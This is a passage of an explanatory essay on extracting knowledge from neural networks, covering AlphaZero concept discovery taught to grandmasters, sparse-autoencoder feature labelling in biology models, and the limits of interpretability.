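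Experts also had to interpret the features that the explanations highlighted. The sensitivity scores picked out λ and μ, but mathematicians had to use their understanding of the parallelogram's geometry to arrive at the natural slope. Fragment length was easier to interpret because biologists already knew how nucleosomes protect DNA. A feature without a familiar name might not have led to a finding.

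These are also published successes. Researchers rarely report explanations that produced no useful hypothesis, so these cases can't show how often the approach works.

### What a direct statistical search would have found

Ernest Davis (2021) argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that conventional statistics would probably have been enough for the knot result. The network had almost three million examples, each with about a dozen inputs, and only three of those inputs mattered. Its only contribution was to identify those three, while the mathematicians found the formula, the counterexamples and the proof.

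Davis is probably right, although a simple table of correlations would have missed part of the answer. A knot and its mirror image have opposite signatures and opposite values of Re(μ), but the same λ and Im(μ). In a balanced collection of knots and mirror images, λ and Im(μ) therefore have no correlation with the signature, and the table would have picked out only Re(μ). A scatter plot might then have led the mathematicians to the other two. A method that considers combinations of inputs, such as a collection of decision trees, would probably have found all three. The small network in *KAN* also suggests that the problem did not need 300,000 adjustable numbers.

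A direct search could also have produced the Alzheimer's result. The researchers ran the same selection procedure on fragment length, methylation and cell type, none of which requires a foundation model to measure, so anyone who tried all three would have obtained the same scores. Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", or using the model to decide what to test first. Such triage would be more valuable if there were thousands of possible measurements.

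For antibiotics, a chemist could count which fragments are unusually common among the active compounds in the 39,312 originally tested. That would be a useful baseline, but it would provide little information about fragments that were rare in that set. The networks could at least make predictions for those fragments, and laboratory tests confirmed some of these predictions.

The strongest case for using a network is the second result in the paper by Davies and colleagues, which concerns representation theory, a branch of algebra. A 40-year-old conjecture held that a certain polynomial can be calculated from its associated graph alone. These graphs can have more than 360,000 nodes, so mathematicians struggle to see patterns in them.

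A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with accuracies between 63% and 98%. These rose to between 95.6% and 99% when the team gave it a smaller part of each graph that earlier research had suggested might be important. The team then used gradients to select the 1% of nodes that most affected the predictions. Edges called extremal reflections were unusually common among these nodes, even though they weren't labelled in the network's input. The pattern reappeared when the team trained the network ten times.

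This clue led the mathematicians to split each graph into two simpler pieces, and they proved that one such split is enough to calculate the polynomial. They also conjectured that every split of this kind works, which would settle the original conjecture. They checked about three million graphs and found no exception, but they had no proof. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have replaced the network here, but he points out that the work required deep mathematical knowledge at almost every stage, from designing the network to interpreting the edges it depended on.

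## Extracting and teaching unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero

If a network relies on a concept that, unlike fragment length, no specialist recognises, people have to learn it before they can use it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first posted as a preprint in 2023, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human chess players lack. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the best players in the world using examples.

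### Knowledge that only the machine has

Chess is a convenient test bed for extracting unfamiliar concepts from a neural network and teaching them to people. Engines have played better than any person for decades, and AlphaZero learned without human games, so it may have formed concepts that people haven't. Centuries of human games show which concepts people already know. An engine can check a move quickly, while a claim about a gene may take months of laboratory work to test. Expert players are also used to learning new ideas by solving puzzles on a theme.

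Schut and colleagues write H for what humans represent and M for what the machine does. The overlap, M∩H, contains shared concepts such as king safety, which McGrath and colleagues looked for with probes. H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. Their main example of M−H is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Press and Golubev (2026) recount in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a person playing this "move 37" at one in 10,000.

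A superhuman chess player doesn't necessarily have concepts that humans lack, since it could win by calculating further ahead with familiar ones. Schut and colleagues set that possibility aside and count both unfamiliar concepts and new ways of reasoning with familiar ones as superhuman knowledge. The definition is broad, and the concepts they describe in detail mostly combine known ideas in unusual ways.

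### From lines of play to a vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing superfluous. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. To find concepts behind plans that unfold over several moves, they compared sequences of positions.

AlphaZero's search program explores many continuations from a position. The researchers took the line of play it chose and a worse line from the same search, and ignored pairs that it rated about equally. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be one layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line and the worse line. They then looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

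minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the alternative at every step, and minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequalities reverse.

A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a working version needs another condition, such as requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher at each step. Suppose an activation has two entries, and subtracting the worse line's activation from the chosen line's gives (1, 2) after the first move and (−1, 2) after the second. The solution is then v = (0, 0.5). It gives zero weight to the first entry, which is higher for the chosen line at one step and for the worse line at the other.

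Real activations constrain the vector far less. Layer 19, the last layer in the main part of AlphaZero's network, has 16,384 entries, while comparing a line of ten positions with five alternatives gives at most 50 inequalities. Some vector will nearly always satisfy them, so finding one is almost no evidence of a concept. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding worse lines that branch off later in the chosen line. Even so, they expected many of the vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to only one position.

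To favour advanced concepts, the researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of its network disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo rating points, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% of the points against the other.

### Counting dimensions

The team chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and stacked the activations into two tables, with one row per position. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions its rows span.

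| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (move choice) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than human games, a difference of about 5%. The two sets of games have almost the same rank at the input, so Schut and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't come from a greater variety of positions. They take it as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games lack, which is why they searched layers 19 and 23.

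Equal input ranks don't rule that out, however. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each record whether one of two patterns is on the board, and a layer outputs x₁, x₂ and their product. Suppose also that the patterns appear only separately in human games, while AlphaZero's games also contain both together. The input rank is then 2 for both sets of games, but the layer's rank is 2 for human games and 3 for AlphaZero's. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference in the layer's rank comes from the positions.

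A dimension with little variation also adds as much to the rank as one with a lot, so the 412 extra dimensions don't amount to 412 extra concepts. Both sets of positions pass through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison reflects the positions people reach rather than what they understand.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one at every step. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero saved during training that agreed with the fully trained network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the fully trained network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student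 on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers link that figure to the 20% rule, so it isn't simply the share of those a student failed to learn.

For the retained concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training to reach. The student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the one trained on random positions. Training on prototypes therefore improved the student's play in general, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from a particular concept.

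The second filter measures novelty. The researchers summarised human games and AlphaZero's games at the chosen layer as two lists of perpendicular directions. They rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from *k* directions in each list and compared the errors:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The best reconstruction of v from the human direction misses by 0.8, and the best from AlphaZero's misses by 0.6, so the novelty is 0.2. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every *k* tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 original candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

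Schut and colleagues preferred a numerical measure because judging novelty from a verbal description is subjective, and any such description will resemble ideas people already have. But the measure may be too lenient. The vectors came from AlphaZero's lines of play, so even a familiar concept might be easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human games. A concept that players understand but seldom get to use could also pass as novel. Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero's choice of move depends on the vector.

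### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

1. The player solved about four puzzles per concept, which gave a baseline.
2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

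The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a total that appears to count the first-phase puzzles twice because players saw them again in the second phase. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
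|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, from 38% to 44%. The 44% would be right for 7 out of 16, but their table lists 7 out of 15.

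One grandmaster's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on a concept that involves a quiet improving move followed by an unusual long-term sacrifice. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. White stands better in this line, but would be losing if Black's pawn had not advanced.

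In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but described the pawn sacrifice as "not natural". The researchers wrote the descriptions of the concept themselves, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the concept's vector with vectors for known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

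Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The article's main text doesn't identify the five concepts on which they didn't improve, so it is hard to say what made those more difficult. It illustrates another concept, moving pieces from one side of the board to the other, but gives no separate score for it. In that example, White seems to have a strong attack on the king's side, but the only way to keep the advantage is to move the queen back and regroup on the other side.

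### Other explanations for the improvement

Four players are too few for a precise estimate, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. If every puzzle were independent, a rough 95% interval for the overall gain of 22 points would run from 4 to 40. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because puzzles for the same player and concept are related. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, and whole-number changes with that split and an average of 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain could still be significantly above zero, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error would imply. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would have gone up about 5%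 of the time.

A larger problem is that the human study had no untaught comparison group, whereas the student networks had a control trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the format or because the puzzles in the third phase happened to be easier. They may also have learned from the answers to distrust the obvious move, since the researchers had chosen positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. A player hesitating between two candidate moves would then pick the less natural one and score better without having learned any specific concept.

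Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first phases may have primed players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, but argue that players at this level are less susceptible to priming than weaker players because they routinely look for such moves. This is reasonable, but the initial scores were low enough that a change in approach could still have raised them. They also list overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty as possible influences. A future study could separate these effects by teaching each player half of the concepts and testing them on all of them. If players improved equally on the concepts they hadn't been taught, the specific concepts wouldn't explain the gain.

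Marking answers against AlphaZero's move also makes the scores ambiguous. AlphaZero's move is a good standard if every alternative loses the advantage, as in the example with the regrouping queen. But if two moves are about equally strong, a player can give a good answer and be marked wrong, and a higher score may partly reflect a better sense of which move AlphaZero would play.

Finally, the grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without verbal definitions. The researchers chose this method because strong players are good at recognising patterns and a written explanation could be wrong. They also suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. But without a definition, nobody can check whether a player learned the concept that the vector represents or a related one that fits the same puzzles. The grandmasters' positive comments are useful evidence that they found the ideas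 interesting, and some of them new, but don't settle which concepts they learned.

The teaching was close to what professionals already do when they study an engine's preferred moves, except that the examples were chosen using concept extraction. To find out whether that helped, researchers would have to compare these puzzles with equally difficult ones chosen without concept vectors.

### Later work on chess and Go

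Other researchers can't repeat the study exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. But the puzzles are public, and researchers can study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used transcoders and a similar method for attention layers to split Leela's computation into sparse directions. They checked some of the directions against chess rules. A direction for the player's own pawns had perfect precision and recall, while one for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen had a precision of 71.5% and a recall of 11.6%. Both concepts were already known, but the researchers hope such methods will eventually help people extract new knowledge.

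Lin and colleagues' main case study shows that machine-only patterns need a test of usefulness because they may be mistakes. White could give checkmate in one move, but Leela's network, playing without search, gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. Lin and colleagues altered individual directions and traced the error to an overestimate of a defensive weakness around one pawn. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines how Leela's network takes future moves into account.

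Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different grandmaster-level network. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the drop may have a more ordinary cause, like the drop for threats in AlphaZero's later layers.

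Some recent work still favours known concepts by design. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Maia-2, a network trained on the games of players at many skill levels. It then chose the SAE whose features best matched 93 known chess concepts, as Simon and Zou did with known labels for proteins. This choice suits a study of how the network imitates people.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, addresses the lack of words for these concepts by having a language model propose yes-or-no rules about chess positions and write each one as a short program. BinProp keeps rules that are true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, unless they largely duplicate a rule it already has. It then explains a move with the rules that best separate positions that follow that move from positions that follow a weaker one.

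Press and Golubev score each rule on new positions. The rule must be true where the advantage remains, false after the weaker move, and false in similar positions where a later mistake has lost the advantage. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 3.1% when they asked it directly for rules and 29.6% with BinProp. Commentary based on probes for 21 known concepts in Leela scored 5.1%. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones 60% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 71%.

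BinProp's rules can be checked and proved wrong, unlike a concept conveyed only by examples. But BinProp doesn't examine the engine's internals, so a good rule describes which positions are favourable rather than what the engine computes. A language model also has to propose each rule, which probably favours familiar concepts such as having more pieces or keeping both bishops. A few rules were more unusual, including one that counts pieces only in a central block of squares. BinProp also improved scores in Go. Press and Golubev mention another 2026 study, by Cui and colleagues, that turns engine lines into written plans and tests whether people and language models can use them.

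Go players have also changed their style without any concept extraction. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this "tension" rose towards the level of modern engines and peaked between 2016 and 2019, soon after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals seem to have learned to leave more fights unresolved at once. But the rise began after 2008, around the time of earlier and weaker Go programs. Historical data also can't separate the influence of AI from other changes in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as evidence that human play also improved after AlphaGo.

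### From games to science

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes games as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing human ones. Schut and colleagues suggest that their framework could apply to other systems but didn't try it on any. Nobody appears to have published a study that extracts, filters and teaches concepts from a scientific model.

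To apply the method to a protein model such as ESM-2, researchers would have to replace several parts of it. AlphaZero's search supplies as many pairs of better and worse lines of play as researchers want, but ESM-2 has no comparable search. Biologists could instead pair protein variants that work with variants that fail, though they would have to test the variants in a laboratory. Earlier versions of the model could still serve as students if its developers had saved them.

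The novelty filter would be harder to adapt to proteins. Human chess games are at least a rough guide to what people know, because people chose the moves. Natural protein sequences come from evolution, so they don't record what biologists understand. Researchers could use proteins designed by people, but these cover a much smaller range. Marking the answers would also be slow, since testing a biologist's prediction about a new protein would take an experiment, while an engine can check a chess player's move.

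## Limits when a model relies on many or novel concepts

Schut and colleagues taught each grandmaster three or four concepts. A scientific model may combine hundreds in one prediction, too many for anyone to keep in mind, even if a specialist would recognise each one. Handling many familiar concepts mainly takes labour and good summaries. A model may also depend on a concept that no specialist recognises, and even one such concept is a problem because the person labelling it has no word for it.

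### The cost of labelling

Kendiukhov's SAE dictionaries for Geneformer, the foundation model of gene activity, contain 82,525 working features. About half matched a database entry, which leaves 39,284 without any annotation. A biologist who spent five minutes on each unannotated feature would need about 3,270 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

Labeling single SAE features may not be enough, because biological rules often involve combinations, such as a gene that needs two proteins at once. The 4,608 SAE features in one layer form about 10.6 million pairs, which would take one person about 440 working years to label at five minutes per pair.

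Many of these feature pairs won't matter. The SAE keeps only 32 features active for each gene in a cell, so researchers could start with pairs that are often active together. But they would still have to test what each pair does. Kendiukhov switched off one SAE feature at a time, which can miss a joint effect, just as mutating only one of two redundant binding sites can.

Labels for one layer are also of little use in the next, because only 2–3% of SAE features have a close match there. Kendiukhov therefore looked for features in different layers that tend to be active for the same gene in the same cell. An early feature for regulating mTORC1, which helps control cell growth, was active together with a later one for autophagy, in which a cell digests its own parts, about 750 times as often as expected by chance. This link agrees with known biology, but more than 97% of features had at least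 one such strong link, so there are also too many links to read through.

Grouping features reduces the number of labels to read. Kendiukhov sorted the SAE features into 141 modules, few enough to read through, according to which ones were active together. Each layer has 6 to 12 modules, and the first layer's six include metabolism, immune signalling and cell division. But each module in that layer contains hundreds of features, and knowing that a feature belongs to the metabolism module reveals little about what it does.

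Dictionaries for language models are far larger. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reports that its researchers found more than 30 million SAE features in one medium-sized model. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The number of features found depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose.

### Rare concepts and the unexplained remainder

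Even these dictionaries are incomplete. Geneformer's SAEs fail to reconstruct 14.7% to 23.2% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer. For scGPT, the other cell model Kendiukhov studied, the range is 6.5% to 14.3%.

Some of what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct may be noise, but it could also include many concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one activation out of 10,000 and, when present, is as strong as the typical activation's distance from the average. It accounts for only about 0.01% of the variation in the activations. An SAE could miss 1,000 such concepts, all in perpendicular directions, and still reconstruct 90% of the variation.

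Rare concepts are also hard for an SAE to learn. Kendiukhov trained each Geneformer SAE on a million activations, so a concept present in one in 100,000 would have appeared about ten times. Kendiukhov counted an SAE feature as dead if it never activated in a separate sample of 100,000, so a feature this rare would be counted as dead about 37% of the time. All the training cells came from one leukaemia cell line, so concepts specific to neurons, for example, might not have appeared at all.

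Replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions shows how much the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct matters on average. This did little harm to PolarBERT's predictions but a lot to GPT-4's. But a failure that affected only one input in 10,000 would barely change the average, even if those inputs were patients with a rare disease.

### Discovery, artefact or noise

Because database matching favours known biology, any new concept is probably among the unlabelled features. Most of these may have other explanations, and each calls for a different check:

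| What an unlabelled SAE feature might be | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Known biology that the databases omit | Search other databases and the literature |
| A pattern in the input that needs no training to detect | Look for a similar feature in a network with scrambled weights |
| A technical effect, such as how a laboratory handled the cells | Look for the pattern in another laboratory's data |
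| A chance pattern in one sample | Test the description on fresh data |
| A new biological concept | Use it to predict the result of an experiment, then do the experiment |

Kendiukhov ran two tests on the unlabelled features in four of Geneformer's layers. Only 2–3% of the features formed groups with similar top genes, but 95–98.5% belonged to the same modules as labelled features. The second result is weak evidence that the unlabelled features mean something, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, because a handful of modules covers nearly every feature in a layer.

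Any single test will let through many false discoveries if real ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 39,284 unlabelled SAE features represent new biology, and that a test passes 80% of these and 5% of the rest. About 2,260 features would pass, but only 14% of them would represent new biology. If a second, independent test had the same error rates, about 350 features would pass both, and 72% of those would represent new biology. Researchers therefore need several checks that fail for different reasons.

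### Automatic labelling with a language model

Language models can label SAE features much faster than people. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the cost and errors of this labeling for the protein-structure model Boltz-1. They sampled 150 features that activate fairly rarely from a 2,048-feature SAE in the middle of the network, and 141 of these were suitable for testing.

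The first test was whether the inputs that activate a feature have anything recognisable in common. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given five stretches of 33 amino acids with some positions highlighted. Four were real examples for the feature and the fifth was an intruder. Guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time. A feature passed if Claude identified the intruder at least half the time, and 17 of the 141 features passed.

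Claude described each feature in a sentence, and the researchers turned these sentences into testable predictions. For instance, if a feature marks the amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place, it should activate more on histidines and cysteines at known zinc sites than on other histidines and cysteines. If the comparison included other amino acids, a feature that simply detected histidine would seem to detect zinc sites.

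Claude named the right amino acids for all 17 features that had passed. Its claims about their surroundings held up in 11 of the 16 cases that the researchers could test. Claude said one feature marked a certain histidine in enzymes called kinases. That feature activated at 9 of the 23 sites with the relevant motif, and was 114 times as likely to activate there as on an average histidine. Claude described another feature as marking the amino acid proline at structural boundaries, but it activated on 86.5% of all prolines. Two of the five failed claims rested on only four and seven examples, so they may still be true.

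The intruder test cost $28.76, or about 20 cents per feature, and Jedryszek and Crook estimate $420 for the whole dictionary. At the same rate, testing Geneformer's 39,284 unlabelled features would cost about $8,000, so money is no longer a serious obstacle to testing single features. Testing every pair of features in one layer would cost about $2.2 million.

It is less clear what the intruder test measures, but a pass mostly shows that a feature prefers one amino acid. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted identified the intruder 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for Claude, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. When the intruder's highlights fell mainly on the same amino acid as those in the real examples, Claude was right only 15% of the time, no better than guessing.

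A low score can also be misleading. In an early version of the test, the researchers limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens (words or word fragments), and it scored 17% on 20 features known to detect single amino acids. With a 512-token limit, it scored 97%. Without these known cases, the researchers could have concluded from a faulty test that the features were meaningless.

The study also complicates the advice to trust SAE features that reappear when researchers retrain the SAE with different seeds, because a feature for a rare, specific concept may fail this test and still be real. Testing only the stable features would have reduced the effort per success by about 80%, but it would have missed 8 of the 17 successes, including three zinc features and the kinase feature. The stable features tended to detect most occurrences of an amino acid, and Simon and Zou found hundreds of amino acid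 detectors even in a scrambled network.

### Describing what no text has named

A language model can describe a concept that has no name by combining familiar words, as in "a histidine followed by an arginine and an aspartate". Kaiser, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) that scientists accept a new concept only when someone relates it to concepts they already have. Einstein's space-time, for example, built on the older ideas of space and time.

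The information given to the language model may be a greater limitation. Claude received short stretches of sequence, so a feature that responds to amino acids far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein might have looked random. When writing descriptions, it also received nearby database entries, which could encourage familiar labels. An unfamiliar concept might then get a name that is only partly right, as may have happened with Evo 2's "prophage" feature.

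A fair test would use concepts that biologists discovered after the language model's training data ended. Even if the model described them well, its descriptions would be harder to verify than to write. Jedryszek and Crook could check the zinc features because a database lists zinc sites. They accept that claims beyond existing annotations would need further evidence, possibly from laboratory experiments.

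### Whether a short explanation exists

Labelling every concept would not necessarily give people an explanation they could use. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that tracing a large AI model's behaviour to individual neurons and circuits will probably never do so.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's first premise is that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. They think explaining a network from its smallest parts is as unpromising as forecasting the weather by following every molecule. The comparison is reasonable, but complex systems, including the weather, can also have useful descriptions at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and concept vectors are such patterns.

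They also assume that an explanation must be short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. The largest models' weights take up terabytes, about a billion times more than a one-kilobyte paragraph. If such a short explanation were possible, they suggest, a far smaller model could have done the same job. But scientists rarely rely on a single paragraph; they divide a subject into parts and use books and computers to keep track of them. Some networks are also much larger than their task requires, as the knot problem showed.

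Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a short explanation leaves out the unusual cases, which account for much of a model's complexity. This is a strong objection if the aim is to guarantee that an AI system will behave safely. It matters less to a biologist looking for a general rule, since a rule that holds for most genes is still a finding.

Their evidence comes mainly from image and language models. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons involved in one task in a language model with 70 billion weights, and those neurons explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Such results are a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon have a complete account of a large model. They are weaker evidence about whether a scientific model can provide a useful clue, as the knot network did.

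### Whether people could learn any concept

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also link explanation to compression, but they are more hopeful. They argue that a network can do well on new data only by exploiting regularities, which make a shorter description possible, so a network that generalises must contain some structure to explain. They caution that a shorter description isn't always easier to understand. For example, a zipped text file is smaller than the original but harder to read.

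The structure could still involve concepts that people can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if the network's computation depends on it and no translation or explanation could help humans understand it. Under this definition, AlphaZero's unusual chess plans are not alien if the grandmasters really learned them.

"Explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that alien concepts play little or no role. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within some class of "explanatory complexity", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak version to be true, but they don't argue that it is.

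They compare the idea to the computer science result that a general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But simulating a system is much easier than understanding it. Evo 2 has 7 billion weights, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 220 years to work out its prediction for one DNA letter, and still wouldn't know why the model made that prediction. For people, the time and memory an explanation requires matter as much as whether the explanation exists.

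Existing discoveries don't show how much scientific models rely on novel concepts, because researchers are much more likely to recognise and publish concepts they understand. The many unlabelled SAE features don't show this either, since they may be noise or ordinary biology.

### New words for machine concepts

Even if people can learn a network's concepts, they may need new words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that a long description in ordinary language might exist for any concept, but consider such descriptions impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form compounds such as "courthouse". A new word should be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful in many situations.

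Researchers tried this with a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary. They used examples of preferred responses to adjust the numbers that represented those words, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. Including one of the new words in a prompt controlled the length of the response. Another word represented the model's own concept of a good response, which helped the researchers identify its criteria.

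Hewitt and colleagues also argue that new words reduce wishful thinking. When researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", they tend to assume it represents what people mean by sentiment. They are more likely to check if the name is unfamiliar.

A name makes a concept easier to discuss, but Hewitt and colleagues recognise that people still have to learn what it means. Their experiment also relied on a model that accepts ordinary language. Geneformer accepts only lists of genes, so biologists would have to learn its concepts from examples, as the grandmasters did, and confirm them with experiments.

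### Learning from a model instead of letting it act

"Microscope AI", a proposal from AI safety research, depends on successfully extracting knowledge from a model. Developers would train a powerful model only to make predictions and would not let it take actions. Researchers would study its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The hope is to benefit from the model's knowledge without having to trust its behaviour.

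Many scientific models already meet microscope AI's restriction on acting, since they only make predictions. But microscope AI requires much more from interpretability than a search for hypotheses does. Goodfire's researchers needed only one feature, fragment length, to build a simple test for Alzheimer's disease. People who wanted to match a model's performance without using its predictions would need to learn nearly everything the model uses to make them.

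When each prediction depends on many concepts, missing a few concepts can leave most predictions only partly explained. Suppose researchers have correctly extracted 95% of a model's concepts, and each prediction depends on 20 of them. If the missing concepts are spread at random, the researchers can fully account for only about 36% of the predictions. They may also have missed an exception that makes a rule dangerous to follow. They could keep using the model's predictions for the cases they can't explain, but they would then be relying on the system that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

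### Knowledge in weights and in a written proof

Another option is to have an AI system write its knowledge down. Kaiser and colleagues distinguish three ways for scientists to respond to a model that predicts well but explains nothing. They can accept its predictions, try to understand its internals, or build a system that produces an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible in this sense if scientists can see its general consequences without exact calculation. The internals of such a system could stay opaque, just as scientists can publish a theory without providing measurements of their brains.

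The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows how a written argument can be checked. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ, which compare remainders after division by a large enough prime p. Even if some values satisfy 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version that the program Lean can check step by step.

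Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in that release so far. Specialists therefore had strong reason to believe that the conjecture was true before they knew why. Later posts (Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*) describe how they came to understand the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof for weeks with other specialists and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then gave a three-hour public lecture in early November.

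The central new idea is a code, a systematic way of representing information, that overcomes the limitations of two older codes. Moshkovitz describes it as "Hadamard with a noise test". Hadamard is one of the older codes, so specialists could understand the new one through a concept they already knew. The lecture did not cover the final part of the argument, and experts are still writing clearer versions.

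Specialists could divide the proof into parts, find the new idea and teach it because the proof consists of explicit steps, which a file of weights lacks. But they wouldn't learn from the proof how the model found it, and understanding the model's internals wouldn't necessarily make the proof easier to follow.

Carter's *The Legibility Problem* similarly separates the question of whether people will understand AI-generated science from whether they can see inside the models. This implies that readable internals would not be enough for understanding, because an AI system could produce far more results than people can study, or express them in concepts that don't correspond to human ones. Carter therefore wants AI systems designed to explain findings as well as systems designed to make them.

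Carter also claims that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, which seems too strong. Millions of people have taken metformin, Carter's own example, for diabetes over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors could rely on clinical trials instead of an explanation. They could do the same for a treatment based on an AI system's theory, because biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and even a perfectly clear theory would need testing in cells and patients.
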